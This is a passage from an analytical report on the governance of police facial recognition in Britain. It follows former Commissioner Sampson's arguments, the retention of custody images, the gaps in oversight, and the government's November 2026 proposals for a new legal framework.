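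The errors make the dispute over retention more serious because every false candidate is a real person whose photograph the police have kept. If forces had deleted the images of unconvicted people, a search could not return any of them as suspects.

How much harm follows depends on how officers use the results. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary published a report on retrospective searches in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's account, some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others knew but did not always check enough. In a few cases officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Some users also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several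 faces, which made the results less reliable. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

A week earlier, the Home Office had announced a replacement algorithm in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Citing independent tests, it called the new algorithm "highly accurate and without bias" and said forces could start using it in 2027. It gave no error rates or threshold. The existing algorithm's bias depends heavily on the threshold, so forces will need both figures to know whether the new one is fair at the settings they choose.

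### Custody images after Sampson

Sampson left office in October 2023. His successor, Tony Eastaugh, reported in December 2024 that forces were still keeping and searching photographs of people they had arrested but never charged. The biometrics post was then vacant for just under a year, until William Webster took over in November 2025. During that gap, as searches multiplied, forces had no Biometrics Commissioner to ask them about deletion. The inspectors reported in November 2026 that the police had kept custody images they should have deleted, and warned that this could damage public confidence, as Sampson had told Parliament nearly four years earlier.

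The government now plans a statute on police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), its response to the consultation, promises "specific powers and obligations" for the police and a new oversight body able to enforce standards. Neither the introduction to that response nor the press announcement contains a time limit for keeping custody images. The new body could ask a court to stop a force from using facial recognition, which Sampson could not do, but stopping searches would not by itself delete the photographs police hold.

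In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans and listed seven unanswered questions on matters such as oversight, technical standards and resources. None concerned the retention of custody images. The government has yet to put the details before Parliament in its Police Reform Bill. Unless the bill or the code of practice that follows it requires forces to delete the images, people the police arrested but never charged will still have to request deletion.

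## Mass surveillance, public trust and whether existing law was enough

### From private cameras to mass surveillance

In October 2023, shortly before he left office, Sampson told the Guardian that Britain was an "omni-surveillance" society. He was less concerned about the cameras the police own than about everyone else's. Most cameras in Britain belong to shops, drivers and householders. Their footage used to do little harm in bulk because people had to watch it themselves and had time for only a fraction. AI removes that limit by searching the footage for a face or a car. The police can therefore use footage from cameras they don't own, and the Surveillance Camera Code, which binds only the police and councils, covers a small fraction of those cameras.

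In his report for 2021–22, Sampson compared the shift to facial recognition to moving from "line fishing to deep ocean trawling". A detective with a videotape looks for one person at one place and time, whereas the software takes in everyone the cameras recorded and sorts them afterwards. He also wrote there that society was "becoming inured to biometric surveillance".

Sampson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that after an important incident, one of a police force's first requests was already often for any dashcam or GoPro footage the public had recorded. The police had once relied on images "of the citizen", which they took in custody, but now relied increasingly on images "from the citizen". Little beyond internal guidelines governed how long they kept this material. He said the police had already built several "inadvertent databases" of photographs by failing to delete pictures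 that software could later compare.

Searching was less advanced. Investigators had long struggled to piece together images from different camera systems and times the way detectives do in films, but Sampson said they were now "very close" to doing so.

He also asked the committee to imagine the police combining several kinds of data. Number-plate cameras could collect "extraordinary amounts of vehicle data", there might be a way to identify the phones inside a vehicle, and intelligence might show that someone seen at one protest had been at another. People who suspected that the police were using all this to predict who would attend the next protest might stay at home or avoid public transport. Of these, he said only that the police definitely had the number-plate system, and he gave no example of a force combining all three. He said that without better evidence on whether surveillance struck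 the right balance with the freedom to protest, "we are guessing", and his own guess was "probably not".

Sometimes only policy limits how the police use a system's capabilities. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech*, described Police Scotland's plan for a three-month trial of BriefCam, an AI system for searching CCTV, on cameras in Aberdeen. The software can recognise faces, but the force rules this out in its proposal and would use it only to match objects. A later proposal could allow facial recognition without any new cameras.

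Sampson thought it would become more important for the police to tell people what they were not doing with surveillance technology, and for people to be able to rely on that. A force cannot give a reliable assurance if it does not understand its own equipment. His office surveyed police forces and other law enforcement bodies, and 91% replied. Some respondents did not fully understand what their surveillance technology could do when they bought it, or afterwards.

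Sampson welcomed the same kind of software for solving crimes and did not intend his argument as a case against the technology. Searching a day's footage for a rapist and following a protester for a year may need the same cameras and program. Only rules about who may search, for whom and for how long separate these two uses, and he thought such rules were missing for most of the cameras the police could use.

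### Possible, permissible and acceptable

Sampson's test for such rules was whether they limited what the police could do with the technology to what the law permits and society accepts. Under this test, the technology has to do what its makers say it does, and the police must use it only for a legitimate purpose authorised by law and in a way that, in his words, "the citizen is prepared to support". He included public support because British policing depends on consent, so accurate software used lawfully could still fail his test if the public did not accept how the police used it.

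Sampson thought the authorities too often answered public fears by pointing to better algorithms. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about a traffic camera in Bristol that had mistaken the word "knitter" on a woman's jumper for a number plate. A Mr Knight from Surrey, who had a personalised plate and had been nowhere near Bristol, received a penalty notice. People are generally "approximately right", he said, while these systems can be "precisely wrong in a way that no human would".

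Since some errors are inevitable, Sampson thought the public's reaction would depend largely on whether they already trusted the organisation responsible. People give a trusted police force the benefit of the doubt, but are more likely to see the same mistake by a distrusted one as evidence that the whole system is failing. This was one reason he kept returning to the unlawfully held custody images. The police were asking the public to trust a more powerful technology after failing for ten years to comply with a court judgment on those images.

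He also expected the police to be able to explain their tools. Some suppliers had told him their algorithms were too complicated to explain, and he answered, "If you are expecting public money, you need to be able to explain it." Before forces bought anything, he wanted them to face questions about bias and about which groups they would use the technology on, but he said he was generally not invited to those discussions.

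Acceptability is the hardest part of the test to apply. Sampson noticed that people told about facial recognition for school lunches tended to say they saw no problem with it, then ask whether they should see one. Some became less comfortable after working through a list of questions. A quick opinion poll would therefore not measure the considered support he had in mind. Majority support also cannot settle whether a practice is fair to a minority whom the software misidentifies more often. The law has to protect that minority even if most people are content.

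Sampson applied the same reasoning to suppliers, above all Hikvision, a Chinese camera manufacturer. In 2021 the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee had reported on the use of surveillance technology in the detention camps for Uyghur Muslims in Xinjiang. Sampson asked Hikvision whether it accepted that the abuses were happening and how far it was involved, and told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the company had not answered in two years. He concluded that the Chinese state controlled Hikvision, though its silence is weak evidence of that. He also said the company had demanded a non-disclosure agreement, which it denied. He withdrew an article from a trade magazine after the magazine cut a paragraph about Hikvision and explained that the company was its main advertiser. In November 2022 the Cabinet Office told government departments to stop installing equipment on sensitive sites if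 it came from companies subject to China's National Intelligence Law. Sampson replied that if the government could not control the data from those cameras, they did not belong in high streets and schools either.

### Whether data protection law was enough

The government believed that other regulators already did much of the Commissioner's work. In a 2021 consultation on data reform, it proposed that the Information Commissioner take over both of Sampson's roles. The 2022 Data Protection and Digital Information Bill instead proposed moving his biometrics casework to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the state's covert surveillance powers. Sampson had suggested this alternative himself. But the bill also proposed abolishing his camera role and the Surveillance Camera Code, which he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights was "on death row", and it did not transfer their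 functions to anyone else.

Sampson said the Home Office wanted to simplify the system so that people would know where to go, and reasoned that because surveillance was "all about data", they should go to the data regulator, the Information Commissioner. The ministry was right that the system was confusing. In 2025 it listed seven bodies or types of body with some part in overseeing police facial recognition, and called the arrangement "fragmented and difficult to understand". The Information Commissioner, unlike Sampson, could also punish organisations that broke the law.

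Sampson replied that live facial recognition is no more "just data protection than DNA profiling is just chemistry". Almost every activity now involves processing data, he said, just as almost every activity involves electricity, yet nobody would ask the energy regulator to oversee them all. He thought it mattered far more that the organisation processing the data could investigate and arrest people. His comparison with DNA is a good one because Parliament did not leave DNA to general data law, as the Home Office acknowledged in its 2025 consultation paper.

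He also gave examples of harm that data protection law does not cover. In one, police officers photographed murder victims and shared the pictures, but the law did not apply to the victims because it protects only living people. This example shows that surveillance is a wider issue than data protection, but it has little bearing on facial recognition in the street, where the cameras scan living people.

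His better evidence was that the Information Commissioner's office had told him his work already covered public cameras, and that it avoided duplicating his guidance. If so, abolishing the Code would have opened a gap in an area the office had deliberately left to him.

Sampson overstated his case when he told the committee that he knew of no data regulator anywhere under the EU's data protection regime that had intervened against police surveillance. Sweden's regulator had fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview AI, a service that searches faces collected from the internet. Bridges had also succeeded against South Wales Police on three grounds, one of them under data protection law. But the British regulator has continued to rely on persuasion. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, reported in August that the regulator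 had called on forces using facial recognition to follow its recommendations.

Local oversight did not make up for this. When Sampson asked forces in a survey who held them to account for biometric surveillance, only four of the 39 that responded mentioned their police and crime commissioner, the official elected to do so.

Instead of a detailed statute, Sampson wanted "clear, indefeasible principles" that the police could not set aside, along with published policies that forces would revise from experience. He did not think regulation alone was enough, and pointed out that China regulates surveillance heavily. "Do not confuse regulation with ethics," he told the committee. He had tried to add a sentence to the Code telling users to act ethically, but the government refused.

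Principles adapt to new technology better than detailed rules do, but they leave more discretion to the people who apply them. If a principle requires a deployment to be "necessary" and the police decide what that means, the police again have the kind of discretion that was a problem in the Bridges case.

Sampson also raised the ideas of licensing and a judge's approval before use. Either would involve an outsider before the police switched the cameras on. These ideas fit awkwardly with his view, in the 2021–22 report, that anyone who denies the police a technology takes over responsibility for the consequences and makes the police less accountable. A judge who refused permission would be denying the police a technology in this way.

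### The gap analysis and the end of the bill

In 2023 Sampson commissioned the surveillance scholars Pete Fussey and William Webster to work out what would be lost if the bill passed. According to the summary in his final annual report (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2024), they concluded that the claim of duplicated oversight "bears little scrutiny" and that keeping the Code was essential. The Code covered matters beyond data, and without it they expected the police and other users to pick whatever suited them from a growing body of unenforceable guidance.

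Fussey and Webster thought much of what would disappear was informal. The office had become the single point of contact for camera users, installers and the public, although no statute required this, and the bill did not give the job to anyone else. Losing the annual report to Parliament would also make surveillance less open to scrutiny. The changes could make regulation more complex, the opposite of what the government wanted. But they did not defend every part of the existing arrangement, and thought the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's office was well placed to take over some of the functions.

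The analysis was written independently, but Sampson commissioned it, and his own office was at stake. It was also a forecast, and because the bill never became law, nobody can check whether the gaps it predicted would have opened or whether other regulators would have filled them. Sampson's surveys give some reason for caution about how much the Code had achieved. It had been in force for about ten years when he found that forces and councils generally did not know what surveillance technology they held or what it could do. This is a reason to strengthen the Code, and it suggests that keeping it unchanged would not have been enough.

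The bill weakened oversight even though it never passed. Staff left because they did not know whether the office would survive, and it managed only four visits to police forces in 2022–23. Sampson also paused work on the national surveillance camera strategy, which relied on volunteers from the industry.

In his final report, Sampson accused the Home Office of a "narrow and disconnected focus" that put at risk both the police's use of new biometrics and the framework for holding them to account. His office had never been fully staffed. The software for national security cases could not correct its own records, so if he and a chief officer agreed to keep someone's fingerprints for two years instead of five, the formal record still showed five. He noted that upgrades were at last under way. He wrote that he was not confident anyone else would take up the office's work.

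The bill fell when the government called a general election for July 2024, and the office survived, though weakened. The surveillance camera post, like the biometrics post, was vacant for a time before Webster's appointment, according to Biometric Update. Webster, the new Commissioner, was one of the two academics who had argued for keeping the Code. He and Sampson agree on much of what the law needs, but his support is not wholly independent.

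### The proposals of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the government accepted that the existing law needed replacing. The Home Office, which had called the legal framework "comprehensive" in 2023, now said that the requirements for facial recognition were spread "across a vast patchwork system" and that the country needed a clear, consistent set of laws. The government no longer argued that the law was good enough because forces could comply with it. This did not mean that the police had been acting unlawfully, and the High Court had upheld the Met's policy seven months earlier.

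The decision followed a consultation that drew 1,261 online submissions and 588 email responses, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The ministry did not treat these responses as representative of public opinion. It also drew on a survey of 3,920 adults. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) reported public support for specific legislation but differing views on its contents.

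The proposals match many of Sampson's requests:

| What Sampson wanted | What the government proposes |
|---|---|
| Binding principles that can cover new technology | A statute on biometrics and similar technologies, intended to cover future ones too |
| A code that reaches beyond the police and councils | A statutory code for the police, a separate one for businesses, and a framework that includes other public bodies |
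| A specialist regulator that people would know to approach | A single independent body that takes over and expands existing oversight roles |
| An "or else" for forces that ignore the regulator | Powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards, with court injunctions in extreme cases |
| Proof that the technology is free of bias before police consider using it | Rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race |
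| Licensing or a judge's approval before use | Neither appears in the announcement, and the court's role begins after a force fails to comply |
| Ethical standards for suppliers | None in the announcement |

The injunction is the clearest improvement on Sampson's position. The new code would also be stronger, since the police must "have regard" to the current Surveillance Camera Code, whereas the Home Office says all forces "must abide by" its replacement. The code for businesses responds to his point that most cameras are private, but it would cover only companies that use facial recognition to tackle crime. It might not cover an ordinary shop or doorbell camera whose footage the police later search with their own software. The rules for the police would then have to govern those searches.

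Another proposal would let the police use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". This would add a requirement that was missing in Bridges, but it may rule out very little unless the statute requires a specific reason to expect someone on the watchlist to be there. With watchlists as long as the Met's, it would be hard to show that nobody on the list could be on a busy London street.

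Webster, as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, made a similar point in his statement of 17 November. His questions included how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and which safeguards would go into the Act and which into the code. He also asked who would decide whether each use of the technology was effective and acceptable, which Sampson's test had left open. He had watched recent live deployments and seen that practice differed between forces, which supports the case for national rules.

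The new law would apply only to England and Wales. In Scotland the police would have to follow a statutory biometrics code. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Home Office consultation 2025 new legal framework for biometrics and forensics* describes powers that Sampson lacked, including investigating complaints from the public. The Scottish commissioner says this model "works exceptionally well". But Scotland has no Act governing live facial recognition, and Webster told O'Sullivan that the code was "a poor substitute for primary legislation". Without an Act, he said, Police Scotland would decide for itself what counts as necessary and proportionate.

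The government has yet to introduce the Police Reform Bill, which will contain the proposals for England and Wales. The UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) lists the bill, but Webster was still waiting for its details when he made his statement. On 25 November, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology. The committee's *New inquiry* (2026) asks what governance would keep police use of technology proportionate and maintain public confidence. Written evidence is open until 3 February 2027.
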